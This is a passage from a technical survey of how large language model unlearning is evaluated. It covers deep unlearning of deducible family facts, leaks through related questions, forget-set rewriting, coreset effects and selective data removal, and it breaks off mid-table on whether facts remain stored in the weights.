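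The number of questions needed therefore depends on the purpose of the test. A hundred questions about randomly chosen facts can give a reasonable estimate of the average leak rate, even if they cover only 0.8% of the facts. They are less reliable for finding rare leaks. If 1% of facts leak whenever someone asks about them, 100 random questions will miss every leak 37% of the time, and it takes about 300 to reduce that risk to 5%. MUSE's questions are not a random sample of facts, which makes its average harder to interpret.

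A low average is little comfort to someone who has asked a company to erase their personal data if their own address still leaks. A test for that purpose has to cover every fact, and LUCID's approach of asking about four questions per fact is a more suitable starting point. Drawing 200 answers to each of LUCID's news questions, as Reisizadeh and colleagues did for their benchmarks, would mean generating and judging almost 14 million answers.

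## Tests that ask related questions from which the fact follows

A test that asked about every fact in the forget set could still miss a leak, because people can infer a fact from the answers to other questions. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an invented woman, Camila Flores, whose child is Wyatt Ross. A model that no longer names Camila's child may still give Xavier Ross as both her husband and Wyatt's father. Anyone who asks both questions can then infer that Wyatt is Camila's child.

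Wu and colleagues call unlearning superficial when the model loses the target fact but retains other facts that imply it. Deep unlearning means the target no longer follows from any facts the model retains.

### The smallest set of facts to remove

To define this precisely, they write $\mathcal{K}$ for the facts the model knows and $\mathcal{R}$ for a set of rules, such as "if A's husband is Z and B's father is Z, then A's child is B". The deductive closure, $\Omega(\mathcal{K}, \mathcal{R})$, contains the known facts and everything that follows from them by applying the rules as often as necessary. An unlearning method that removes a set of facts $U$ has deeply unlearned the target $k$ when

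$$k \notin \Omega(\mathcal{K} \setminus U,\; \mathcal{R})$$

Such a set is minimal if returning any one of its facts would make the target deducible again.

Suppose Camila and Xavier also have a daughter, Nora, who is not in the original example, and the model knows seven facts: Camila's child is Wyatt, Wyatt's mother is Camila, Wyatt's father is Xavier, Camila's husband is Xavier, Camila's child is Nora, Wyatt's sister is Nora, and Nora's father is Xavier. Two more of Wu and colleagues' rules apply. If B's mother is A, then A's child is B. If A's child is C and B's sister is C, then A's child is B.

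To forget that Camila's child is Wyatt, the model must also forget that Wyatt's mother is Camila, which is the same fact in reverse. But the relationship would still follow from the facts about Xavier alone, or from those about Nora alone. The table shows the four minimal ways to prevent both deductions.

| Also removed | Still known |
|---|---|
| Camila's husband is Xavier; Camila's child is Nora | Wyatt's father, Wyatt's sister, Nora's father |
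| Camila's husband is Xavier; Wyatt's sister is Nora | Wyatt's father, Camila's child Nora, Nora's father |
| Wyatt's father is Xavier; Wyatt's sister is Nora | Camila's husband, Camila's child Nora, Nora's father |
| Wyatt's father is Xavier; Camila's child is Nora; Nora's father is Xavier | Camila's husband, Wyatt's sister |

Forgetting one fact therefore means forgetting at least three of the other six. The last option requires forgetting four, because a model that has lost only the fact that Nora is Camila's child can still deduce it from knowing Camila's husband and Nora's father. The logic doesn't determine which option is best. One erases Camila's marriage and her link to her daughter, while another erases Wyatt's links to his father and sister.

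Wu and colleagues score a method by its recall, the share of a minimal set that it has removed, using whichever minimal set $U^*$ gives the highest figure:

$$\mathrm{recall} = \max_{U^*} \frac{|U \cap U^*|}{|U^*|}$$

Accuracy is the share of facts outside that set that the model keeps. Suppose a method removes only the target, its reverse and the fact about Wyatt's father. These are three of the four facts in one minimal set, so the method's recall is 0.75 and its accuracy is 1. But the target still follows from the facts about Nora. Whenever the true recall is below 1, the target can still be deduced.

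Finding the minimal set with the highest recall can be NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly for large cases. Wu and colleagues instead generate many minimal sets at random. For more than half of the facts in their data, this produced 6 to 17 different sets.

### Forgetting one family fact

Their dataset, now usually called Eval-DU, describes 100 invented people through 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, with 48 rules that link the relationships. (Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, give its size as 862 facts.) Wu and colleagues fine-tuned four models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on the dataset, then tried to remove 55 family facts, one at a time, using gradient ascent, NPO, task vectors and Eldan and Russinovich's Harry Potter method.

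Gradient ascent could suppress the target alone without much damage, but deep unlearning did far more. At a recall of at least 0.8, the best result for unlearning a single fact was from gradient ascent on Llama 2, which kept 77% of the other facts it should have kept. Even then, the target may still have been deducible. Eldan and Russinovich's method kept between 7% and 21%.

This test is demanding because the training data contained only the target and did not indicate which other facts should be forgotten. Forgetting spread to other facts, but it did not follow the logical relations between them. After gradient ascent, the two Llama models kept more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family facts outside the minimal set, which did not need to be forgotten. These family facts were probably forgotten more because they resembled the target, as Ren and Sutherland's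 similarity term would predict.

A retrained model would fail this test too. If we trained a model on everything except the statement that Camila's child is Wyatt, it would still learn who her husband is and who Wyatt's father is. Deep unlearning is therefore a standard for removing knowledge rather than data.

The rules also don't always hold for real families. Camila could be married to Wyatt's father and be Wyatt's stepmother rather than his mother. For real people, related facts often make a conclusion likely without proving it.

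### Inference from real facts

Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, replaced the fixed rules with a language model as judge. They took facts from YAGO3-10, a knowledge graph built from sources including Wikipedia, and chose 200 that each model already got right. After unlearning, they asked the model yes-or-no questions about related facts, with "unknown" as a third option, and kept the facts it still affirmed with enough confidence. They looked for chains of up to three facts linking the unlearned fact's subject to its object. OpenAI's o4-mini then rated from 0 to 5 how confidently someone could infer the unlearned fact from the remaining facts alone.

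In one case, the target fact was that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. After unlearning, the model's confidence in this fact was too low for it to count as known. But the model still affirmed that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owns Brookfield Place, and the judge inferred the target fact from these two statements. The inference is plausible but far from certain, since an architect can be known for working with a company without having designed all its buildings.

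Wei and colleagues tested five unlearning methods on Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion), in 40 combinations of model, method and training set-up. Their effectiveness score is the proportion by which unlearning reduces the judge's rating, so a fall from 5 to 1 scores 0.8. In most combinations, the score was at least 20% lower when the judge could use related facts than when it considered only the target.

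That percentage is misleading for methods that had barely worked in the first place. The score for one version of NPO fell by 94%, but only from 0.181 to 0.010. In the 12 combinations that scored above 0.5 on the target alone, the drop ranged from 2% to 31%, with a median of about 15%. Ten of these 12 had also changed the model's answers to more than a fifth of the nearby questions that should have been unaffected. In the other two, the score fell by 24% and 15%. Related facts do weaken unlearning that otherwise seems to work, but by less than the headline figure.

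The judge seems reasonably reliable. Wei and colleagues checked 50 cases by hand and found no sign that the judge had used outside knowledge, and its ratings correlated strongly with those of human readers. However, the judge makes the deduction, not the unlearned model, so the test shows what a capable person could infer from the model's answers. That is the right thing to measure for privacy, but it doesn't show that the model would reach the conclusion itself.

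### Choosing which links to cut

If the supporting facts are the problem, a developer could add them to the forget set. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method, DUMIC, for choosing which ones to add. In its example, unlearning may remove the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings but leave the fact that both are children of Arthur and Molly Weasley.

DUMIC searches the original model for chains of facts that connect the two people, using both its answers and names decoded from its middle layers. A language model discards chains that do not support the target. DUMIC then treats each remaining fact as a link in a network, weighted by the model's confidence in that fact. It finds a minimum cut, the set of links with the lowest total weight whose removal breaks every chain, which can be computed quickly. The method therefore tends to remove facts that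 the model knows less well, which are not necessarily the facts that matter less.

Wang, Niu and colleagues tested the method on 100 facts from the Harry Potter books, using a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model. The table gives their results for NPO with a retain term. The first score, which has a maximum of 1, measures how far unlearning weakened the supporting chains. A chain's strength is that of its weakest fact, and one wrong answer breaks the chain.

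| Model | Facts in the forget set | Chains weakened | Nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Targets only | 0.387 | 0.926 |
| Gemma | Targets and all supporting facts | 0.999 | 0.196 |
| Gemma | Targets and minimum cut | 0.583 | 0.844 |
| Qwen | Targets only | 0.555 | 0.948 |
| Qwen | Targets and all supporting facts | 0.947 | 0.613 |
| Qwen | Targets and minimum cut | 0.883 | 0.891 |

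On Qwen, the cut achieved most of the effect of removing every supporting fact with much less damage, but the trade-off was less favourable with other methods. With gradient ascent on Qwen, the share of nearby answers that stayed unchanged was 0.885 after removing the targets alone and 0.745 after the cut, close to the 0.707 after removing everything. With gradient ascent on Gemma, removing everything gave a perfect score for weakening the chains, but a broken model would also get that score, and the scores for nearby facts and reasoning fell to zero.

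The cut can only block chains that the search has found. For Gemma, the search found 1,376 valid chains, compared with 2,794 in a reference graph built from the books. Results were also worse with more targets. On Qwen, the average score across five unlearning methods was 0.99 for 50 targets and 0.73 for 200. The score measures the loss of supporting facts, some of which DUMIC puts in the forget set, so the gains show that training on those facts suppresses them, but not that readers or the model can no longer infer the target.

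### Recalling a fact or deducing it afresh

Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, tested the unlearned model's own answers to indirect questions. Their evaluation protocol, SUITE, covers 25 facts on each of four topics, including the 1986 Challenger disaster. A direct question asks how many seconds after liftoff Challenger broke apart. A reversed question asks which space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff. An indirect question avoids the name and asks how many seconds into the flight the disaster of January 1986 occurred. Each question has 15 variants, and a fact counts as forgotten only if none of them reveals it.

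The models train on direct and reversed questions but never on indirect ones. For comparison, Peleg and colleagues trained models on only direct questions about the facts to forget, with a less varied retain set. The table shows the percentage of Challenger facts that a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model still revealed. JensUn and JensUn++ train the whole next-token distribution towards a refusal.

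| Method | Narrow set: direct | Narrow set: direct or indirect | Narrow set: reversed | SUITE: direct or indirect | SUITE: reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 92 | 92 | 100 | 92 | 100 |
| Gradient difference | 0 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| NPO | 16 | 28 | 92 | 12 | 0 |
| RMU | 4 | 80 | 100 | 68 | 96 |
| JensUn | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| JensUn++ | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

After narrow training, indirect questions exposed another 19 of the 25 facts in the RMU model, but only three more in each of the gradient difference and NPO models. Peleg and colleagues found that every capitalised "Challenger" triggered RMU's effect, while "challenger" in lower case did not. This explains why questions that left out the name still exposed the facts, and it fits Thaker and colleagues' evidence that RMU's effect depended on particular words.

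The example mostly tests recall, although Peleg and colleagues describe the indirect questions as requiring multi-hop reasoning. The model has to identify the January 1986 disaster as Challenger's and then recall the 73 seconds. The date doesn't imply that number, so a model that answers correctly must either still have the fact or have guessed.

It would be different if the model had kept the times of the launch and the break-up and subtracted one from the other. A model can deduce a fact this way even if unlearning has removed every trace of it. The leak would matter just as much to someone who wanted the information kept secret, but it would not show that the unlearning method had failed to remove what it targeted.

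To separate deduction from recall, an experimenter could train a reference model on the supporting facts but not the target. If the reference model answered a related question correctly 60% of the time and the unlearned model did so 65% of the time, deduction would explain most of the unlearned model's success. If the reference model were correct only 5% of the time, the unlearned model would probably still be recalling the target. The synthetic families in Eval-DU would suit this experiment because the experimenter controls every fact.

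The wording of a question can also give the model one of the facts it needs, as when the question asks for the wife of "Wyatt's father, Xavier Ross." If a question contains all the necessary facts, a correct answer shows only that the model can reason. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that some tests give the model substantial new information and may re-teach it what it had forgotten. They recommend supplying as little information as possible.

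### Where should forgetting stop?

Critics of sample-level unlearning want to remove the knowledge behind a question-answer pair, but the boundaries of that knowledge are undefined until someone decides what the model should keep. Peleg and colleagues write that the retain set "defines the effective forget set". For example, the year of Challenger's first flight is not part of the disaster, but a method has no basis for treating questions about the shuttle differently from questions about its destruction unless the training data makes that distinction.

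The original model could answer 44% of the questions about the shuttle that did not concern the disaster. After unlearning by narrow training with gradient difference, RMU, JensUn or JensUn++, it answered none, and with NPO it answered 16%. Some methods also disrupted its answer to a question about which letter is the first to appear twice in "Challenger".

SUITE marks what a model should still know with retained questions in 16 tiers, from facts about the shuttle itself to more distant topics such as other accidents. It adds questions that share the wording of the forget set but not its subject. This raised gradient difference's average on retained questions from 23.8% to 45.2%, against 51.1% for the original model. Peleg and colleagues write that retention improved for every method except RMU, but NPO's average fell slightly, from 40.8% to 39.8%. They also tuned the methods on the Challenger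 topic, so these results may somewhat overstate how well the methods work. When the model had to forget all four topics in turn, it still revealed only 3% of the facts with JensUn++, but its score on the closest retained questions fell from 44% to 38.7%. The other four methods in that test scored between 17% and 31%.

SUITE and Eval-DU can lead to opposite judgments about forgetting the same fact. Peleg and colleagues want the model to keep every fact separate from the target. In the family example, Camila's marriage is a separate fact, so forgetting it would count as damage. Under Wu and colleagues' definition, forgetting it may be part of removing the target fact. Neither judgment is wrong, because they reflect different requests.

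The narrow request is often the right one. Two of SUITE's topics are Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship, where the model should forget sensitive details but still know who these people are. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri give a similar example, in which the model should forget a birth date or address from a biography but remember the person's career. Forgetting only some details is harder when the training text mixes them with the details to keep in one passage.

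Supporting facts often concern other people. If Camila asked a company to remove her link to Wyatt, removing the supporting facts could also remove Nora's link to her mother, which Nora had not agreed to. There may also be too many supporting facts to remove. The Harry Potter targets each had about 30 supporting chains in the reference graph, although Wang, Niu and colleagues chose the targets with the most chains.

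Narrow deletion is inadequate when the harm comes from anyone learning the fact. If a reader can infer a patient's diagnosis from the names of a clinic and a drug, stopping the model from stating the diagnosis does little to protect the patient. Someone then has to decide whether to remove the clinic or the drug, because no loss function determines which to remove without a retain set.

### Can constraining the listed prompts close the gap?

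Yang and colleagues' loss does not cover related or reworded questions, so any effect on them depends on generalisation. A recent theorem shows that a constraint on the listed prompts guarantees little by itself. In *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning*, Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sample several answers to each listed question, choose one that scores well on a measure such as difference from the original answer, and train the model on it. The method never uses the target answer. They prove that, in an idealised setting, the model's answers converge on the highest possible score.

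The guarantee covers only the listed forget questions, and it assumes none of them is also a retained question. In the idealised setting, the objective does not depend on the model's output distribution for questions on neither list, so that distribution can be anything. The theorem does not describe how forgetting spreads through the weights of a real model.

SUITE gives some evidence that it can spread well. After training on direct questions alone, the JensUn++ model revealed only 4% of the facts when asked reversed questions, compared with 92% for NPO. This is encouraging for distribution-level methods. However, gradient difference, which has no such constraint, revealed only 8%, although it did much more damage to retained knowledge. The JensUn++ model also could not answer any of the questions about the shuttle's other history in this test. It had probably learned to refuse questions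 about Challenger in general, which would block answers to the reversed questions without removing the facts.

For facts that people can deduce, the limit is more basic. Suppose a model correctly names Camila's husband and Wyatt's father each 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, someone who asks both questions will get both facts about 90% of the time. The model's output distribution for a question about Camila's child doesn't affect this figure. If the two supporting facts are in the retain set, a perfect unlearning method will preserve them, and the target will remain deducible. JensUn++ matches the original model's whole distribution on retained questions, which should preserve such facts more faithfully.

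The gap closes only if the model also forgets the supporting facts, either because a developer includes them in the forget set or because forgetting happens to spread to them. If the developer includes them, distribution-level training isn't essential. Wang, Niu and colleagues tested five methods, including plain gradient ascent and NPO, and all five weakened the supporting chains more when the forget set included a minimum cut than when it contained only the targets.

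## Experiments that change which examples are removed

Adding supporting facts to the forget set helps, which suggests another explanation for the leaks. Perhaps sample-level losses are good enough, and developers have been giving them too few examples or the wrong ones. If so, a loss that fails with one wording of a fact should do much better with several, and there would be less reason to replace it.

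### Facts in one wording or three

Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri came close to testing this directly. They had GPT-4o write more wordings of each fact about Eval-DU's families and TOFU's invented authors, producing the datasets Eval-DU+ and TOFU+. For example, "Reid Perry has Richard Perry as his father" also appears as "The father of Reid Perry is Richard Perry". They fine-tuned Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 billion) on the same facts in different wordings, then removed some of the facts with gradient ascent or task vectors.

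The experiments used one group of wordings for training, another for unlearning and a third for testing, so every score measures how far forgetting carries over to a wording the model has never seen. The score on Eval-DU+ is the probability of the keyword that completes the sentence, and the score on TOFU+ is the probability of the answer.

Learning itself carried over only partly to unseen wordings. After training on one wording of each Eval-DU+ fact, Llama 2 averaged 0.95 on the training sentences but only 0.47 on unseen wordings. Training on three wordings raised the score on unseen wordings to 0.68. On TOFU+, where the whole answer changes, the score on unseen wordings was 0.12 after training on one wording and 0.16 after training on three.

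Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri applied each unlearning method with increasing strength and plotted how much of the knowledge meant to be kept remained against how much of the target knowledge remained, both as shares of their starting values. They scored each method by the area under this curve. A score of 0.5 means that the model lost both kinds of knowledge at the same rate, and a method that removed only the target knowledge would score 1. Each cell in the table gives the score with one wording per fact in the forget set, then the score with three.

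| Wordings in training | Llama 2, Eval-DU+: gradient ascent | Llama 2, Eval-DU+: task vectors | Gemma 2, Eval-DU+: gradient ascent | Gemma 2, Eval-DU+: task vectors | Llama 2, TOFU+: gradient ascent | Llama 2, TOFU+: task vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for every fact | 0.62, 0.63 | 0.62, 0.69 | 0.57, 0.61 | 0.59, 0.66 | 0.59, 0.59 | 0.59, 0.59 |
| Three for target facts only | 0.56, 0.58 | 0.60, 0.65 | 0.52, 0.54 | 0.56, 0.60 | 0.58, 0.58 | 0.58, 0.58 |
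| Three for retained facts only | 0.62, 0.64 | 0.64, 0.71 | 0.69, 0.67 | 0.65, 0.70 | 0.64, 0.65 | 0.62, 0.63 |
| Three for every fact | 0.63, 0.64 | 0.62, 0.72 | 0.63, 0.65 | 0.65, 0.67 | 0.63, 0.64 | 0.64, 0.65 |

The comparison within each cell is the most direct test of the rival explanation, and the differences are mostly small. If we include a third model, Qwen 3 (4 billion parameters), and average over the four kinds of training, tripling the wordings in the forget set raised the Eval-DU+ score by about 0.02 for gradient ascent and 0.06 for task vectors. On TOFU+, the gains were about 0.004 and 0.014. Three wordings from the same language model may be too similar to cover the ways people ask about a fact, so a larger and more varied set could still help more.

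Scores for retained facts were poor after unlearning, whether the forget set contained one wording or three. For Llama 2 trained on one wording, the score for retained Eval-DU+ facts started at roughly 0.47. When gradient ascent had lowered the score for the target facts to 0.1, the retained score had fallen to 0.16 with one wording and 0.17 with three. Task vectors did a little better with three wordings (0.22) than with one (0.14).

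The wordings in the training data mattered more. Target facts were harder to remove when the model had learned them in three wordings. Unlearning usually worked better when the retained facts had three wordings, and somewhat better when every fact did. Qwen 3's results followed much the same pattern, with one small exception, although Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri describe them as consistent throughout.

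They thought that several wordings might embed a fact more deeply, or might help the model store it in a more organised way, making it easier to remove. They take the last row as support for the second idea. However, a fact with three wordings also appeared three times as often in training, since the number of passes through the data stayed the same. The second and third rows may therefore show only that a model retains what it has seen more often. Repeating one sentence three times would have separated the effects of variety and repetition.

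### Facts that share a paragraph

Ordinary text rarely gives each fact its own training example. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri therefore also trained models on paragraphs that each covered everything about one person, in three versions. They then tried to remove 100 randomly chosen facts out of the 862 in Eval-DU+. Gemma 2 scored between 0.45 and 0.52, so it lost the facts it was meant to keep about as fast as the ones it was meant to forget. The scores rose to between 0.57 and 0.61 when every fact in the paragraph had its own sentence. When the task was to forget everything about ten people, the scores were 0.55 or 0.56.

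Adding a retain set did not solve the problem. With gradient difference, Llama 2 scored about 0.47 on scattered TOFU+ facts that it had learned from paragraphs, whether the forget set had one wording per fact or three. For whole authors, it scored 0.65 with one wording and 0.73 with three. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that a model trained on paragraphs may attach all the facts about a person to the person's name, which would make it hard to remove just one. They leave the mechanism to later work.

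These results support part of the rival explanation, because the same loss can work tolerably or fail completely depending on how the model learned the facts. But a developer who receives a deletion request can't rewrite the training text. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri propose keeping details that people may want removed apart from other material, but admit that such requests are hard to predict. They tested only fine-tuned models and didn't try an objective that constrains the whole output distribution, so the paragraph problem could affect such an objective too.

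### Rewriting the forget set

A developer can rewrite the forget set, though. *ReLearn* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) changes both the questions and the answers. For each question, a language model writes a simple rewording, one version with added context, one with typing errors and one with a different logical form. If the original asks for an invented person's email address, the last version might ask what contact information she has that includes her email address.

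The language model also writes a relevant but deliberately vague new answer to each question, for example that people can reach her through an electronic messaging system. A further check sends back answers that reveal anything sensitive. To keep the model being trained from tying its new behaviour to the question-answer format, Xu and colleagues turn some of the material into sentences for it to complete and mix in general questions from other sources. Writing the new examples cost them about $0.42 per dataset.

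ReLearn then trains the model in the ordinary way to give the vague answers, and adds loss terms that protect the retain set. No term directly lowers the probability of the original answer, which falls because the vague answers become more likely and the probabilities must sum to one. This addresses Yang and colleagues' complaint that the usual losses don't specify where the removed probability should go, although ReLearn still trains on particular listed answers.

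The table shows results for Llama 2. KnowUnDo contains questions that GPT-4 wrote about sensitive personal details, and its test questions are not used in training.

| Method | KnowUnDo: forgotten | KnowUnDo: retained | TOFU: forgotten | TOFU: retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.94 |
| Gradient difference | 1.00 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| NPO with a retain term | 0.99 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
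| ReLearn | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.98 |

On TOFU, ReLearn trained only on rewritten questions and was tested on the originals, so its forgetting carried over to wordings it had not trained on. The model may have lost the facts, or it may have learned to give vague answers to questions about certain people, much as refusal training carries over to paraphrases.

The forgetting score counts a reply as forgotten if it contains fewer than 30% of the key entities in the reference answer, or if it contradicts that answer. A reply that contains one of four key entities would pass. Gibberish would also pass, which explains the near-perfect scores of the other two methods. One model trained with NPO answered a question about contacting an invented person by repeating the word "at". Three volunteers rated replies out of 5, giving ReLearn 4.30 for forgetting and 4.72 for relevance, and NPO 4.82 and 1.22.

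ReLearn was therefore compared with models that had largely broken down. In the experiments of Wang, Jing and colleagues, by contrast, NPO barely forgot anything. Neither study shows how ReLearn compares with NPO at a moderate setting. ReLearn did hold up better when Xu and colleagues stored the weights at lower numerical precision. The forgetting score fell by 9.7% for gradient ascent and 18.2% for NPO but rose by 1.4% for ReLearn.

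Xu and colleagues also tested ReLearn with half as much general data as rewritten data, instead of equal amounts. This lowered the ROUGE-L score on retained questions from 0.68 to 0.61 and left the score on forgotten questions almost unchanged (0.27 against 0.28). They also applied ReLearn to a model that NPO had already damaged. Forgetting stayed at a similar level, and the model recovered much of the knowledge it was meant to retain, though less than models unlearned with ReLearn alone had kept.

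Neither experiment removes the question variants. Testing whether they matter would require training on vague answers to only the original questions and comparing the results. ReLearn changes the questions, the answers and the direction of training at once, so we can't tell from its success whether earlier methods fell short because of their forget sets or their losses.

### When a small subset seems to be enough

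By contrast, *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect* (2025) reports that small random subsets of the forget set work about as well as the full set. A coreset is a small part of a dataset that can stand in for the whole. If this is right, the methods tested did not need more examples or carefully chosen ones.

It would also mean that unlearning can affect much more than the examples it trains on, since a few texts would be enough to suppress what the others contain. Critics of sample-level unlearning have the opposite concern, that forgetting is too narrow.

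A model retrained without a random 5% of a collection of virology papers would still know virology from the rest. Unlearning that trains on only that 5% but makes the model lose the whole subject has removed far more than deleting those papers from the training data would.

The effect probably depends on what the forget set contains. Virology papers share vocabulary, style and subject matter, so by Ren and Sutherland's formula, a training step that suppresses one passage should also affect many others. The tests can make this spread look more precise than it is. If they measure accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the subject, a method that reacts to particular words, as RMU did, will do well after training on only a few texts that contain those words.

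Separate facts have much less in common. The TOFU split with ten authors to forget has 200 pairs, so a random 5% would be ten pairs, and on average about three of the ten authors would have no pair in the subset. A pair about the job of Takashi Nakamura's father contains no information about the title of a book by Xin Lee Williams. Forgetting could still spread between them because both are questions about invented authors, but it would then tend to spread to the retained authors too. A small subset can replace the full set only if the examples to forget share something that the examples to keep lack. In the paragraph experiments, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri found it easier to remove whole people than facts scattered across many people, which fits this account.

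### Deleting data instead of suppressing answers

If the aim is to remove the influence of data, developers also have to work out which examples to remove. In *Distributional Machine Unlearning via Selective Data Removal*, a revised version of their *Distributional Unlearning*, Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo (2025) ask how much of an unwanted domain a developer has to delete. As before, the edited data must diverge by at least $\alpha$ from the unwanted distribution $p_1$ and by at most $\varepsilon$ from the wanted distribution $p_2$.

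They work through a case with two bell curves of variance 1, whose means we can set at 0 for the unwanted data and 2 for the wanted data. The divergence between two such curves is half the squared distance between their means, so it starts at 2. If the developer accepts $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the edited curve's mean can be as high as 2.45, which gives

$$\alpha = \frac{2.45^2}{2} \approx 3$$

That is more than the 2 the developer would get by keeping only the wanted data. But the edited mean lies beyond both original means, and deleting unwanted examples can't realistically move the mean that far. To exceed 2, the developer would also have to delete some of the wanted examples or add new ones.

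A second case shows the difference between random and selective removal. The two distributions now have means of 0 and 0.5, with 1,000 examples from each, and the developer fits a single bell curve to the remaining examples. With nothing deleted, the curve's mean is about 0.25. With all the unwanted examples deleted, its mean is 0.5 and its divergence from the unwanted distribution is 0.125. To get half that divergence, the curve's mean has to reach 0.354.

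Random removal leaves the average of the remaining unwanted examples at about 0, so about 59% of them must be deleted. Allouah and colleagues' selective rule instead deletes the unwanted examples furthest from the mean of the wanted data. Most of these are well below 0, so deleting them raises the average of the unwanted examples that remain, and deleting about 13% is enough. They proved that in one dimension, selective removal has the greatest advantage when the two distributions are close together.

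In their simulations and experiments, they measured the percentage of the unwanted data that had to be removed to halve the model's score on the unwanted domain (or, for the bell curves, to reach half the divergence that full removal produces).

| Data | Random removal | Best selective removal |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curves close together | 65% | 18% |
| Bell curves far apart | 65% | 50% |
| Online comments containing profanity | 100% | 85% |
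| Text-message spam data | 90% | 75% |
| Photographs of cats | 80% | 50% |

Allouah and colleagues report that, across these results, their methods delete 15% to 82% less than removing the whole domain. Some of this reduction comes from aiming for only half the effect. Random removal also deletes 35% less in the first two rows. On real data, the advantage over random removal is 15 to 30 percentage points, and the comments still required deleting most of the domain.

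The profane comments show why a developer might not want to delete them all. They made up 8.6% of the collection, and the model was meant to recognise toxic comments in general. Deleting up to 60% of them hardly affected its performance on other comments, but deleting all of them sharply reduced that performance, because the model had also been learning from them what toxicity looks like.

### Why this does not constrain a model's answers

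Allouah and colleagues' method selects data for removal. It does not constrain what a model may answer, and the two divergence conditions describe the dataset rather than the model's output distribution. They do prove a result about models trained on the edited data. If $h$ is the best predictor for the edited data and $h_1$ is the best one for the unwanted domain, their log losses $\mathcal{L}$ on that domain satisfy

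$$\mathcal{L}(h; p_1) - \mathcal{L}(h_1; p_1) \ge \alpha - \mathrm{KL}(p_{1,X} \,\|\, p_X)$$

The last term is the divergence between the inputs without their labels, which for question-answer data means the questions without their answers. Suppose a developer deletes most of the pairs about Hsiao Yun-Hwa but keeps a few correct ones. Questions about her become rare, so the edited data diverges from the unwanted domain. But the remaining pairs still give the right answers, so this divergence comes only from the questions being rarer. The last term can then cancel $\alpha$ completely, in which case the result doesn't guarantee any forgetting.

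The 13% figure in the example has a similar weakness. Removing that share of the unwanted examples moves the fitted curve far enough, but the other 87% are still in the dataset. That may be acceptable for reducing a model's exposure to a style of writing, but it would not satisfy someone who had asked for their records to be deleted.

### Ranking text by a language model's representations

*Learning What to Forget* (Mohanty, Tang and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to text, which doesn't follow a bell curve. Its method, MAMUSHI, represents each text by a list of numbers taken from inside a language model and trains a classifier on these lists to distinguish unwanted texts from wanted ones. If both classes have equal weight and the classifier gives a text a 90% chance of belonging to the unwanted domain, the text is about nine times as likely in that domain as in the wanted one. MAMUSHI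 deletes the texts for which this ratio is highest.

Mohanty and colleagues prove that with the true ratios and a fixed number of deletions, this rule is the best possible for both divergence conditions at once. It can beat the distance rule, as the bell curves above show. Deleting the examples furthest from the wanted mean also removes a few at the high end that are more typical of the wanted data than of the unwanted data. Ranking by the ratio keeps them, which cuts the necessary deletions from about 13% to 10%. With a trained classifier in place of the true ratios, the guarantee weakens as the classifier's errors grow.

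They tested MAMUSHI with Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 on toxic comments and on posts from internet discussion groups. After deleting part of the unwanted text, they fine-tuned a fresh model on the remaining text and compared its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, with that of a model trained only on wanted text. MAMUSHI generally came closest to that reference, although other rules did slightly better on toxic comments with Qwen when there were few deletions.

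They also combined the selection rules with two methods that change an existing model. NegGrad+ is gradient ascent with a term for the retain set, and SalUn changes only the weights that matter most for the examples to forget. The table shows how much of the unwanted discussion-group text each combination needed to raise Qwen's perplexity on that domain halfway to the reference model's. The coreset rule here selects typical examples of the unwanted domain.

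| Method | Random selection | Coreset selection | MAMUSHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 62% | 64% | 24% |
| NegGrad+ | 61% | 26% | 21% |
| SalUn | 40% | 35% | 36% |

These figures show limits to the coreset effect. With random selection, NegGrad+ needed about as much data as retraining to get halfway, so a few random examples were far from enough. SalUn depended much less on the choice of examples. Mohanty and colleagues say it can remove the concept using almost any subset, but it still needed more than a third of the data. The limit on side effects was also loose, allowing perplexity on the wanted text to rise to 5.6 times its starting value.

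Mohanty and colleagues choose the data that goes into retraining or another unlearning method, and they state that they do not edit the model to remove a concept. If that method is NegGrad+, the last step is gradient ascent on a list of examples, so their form of distributional unlearning can still use a sample-level loss.

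## Tests of whether the knowledge is still in the weights

An unlearned model's weights could still contain the facts even if it answers every reworded, repeated and related question as if it had never seen the forget set, because different weights can produce identical answers. For example, a toy model could raise the logit of the correct answer to question $i$ by $a \times b_i$, where each $b_i$ stores one fact and all the facts share the gate $a$. With $a = 1$ and $b_i = 4$, the stored fact makes the odds of the correct answer about 55 times higher. Setting either $a$ or every $b_i$ to zero removes this effect for all the facts. The two resulting models answer every question identically, but the one with $a = 0$ still stores all the facts in its $b_i$ values.

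Further training can distinguish a model whose gate is closed but whose stored values are intact from one whose stored values are gone. Training the first model on a few of the facts reopens the gate, so the other facts come back too. The same training restores only the facts it covers in the second model. The table adds a third case, in which each fact has its own gate.

| What unlearning did | Are the facts still stored? | After training on a few facts |
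|---|---|---|
| Closed a shared gate | Yes | The other facts return |
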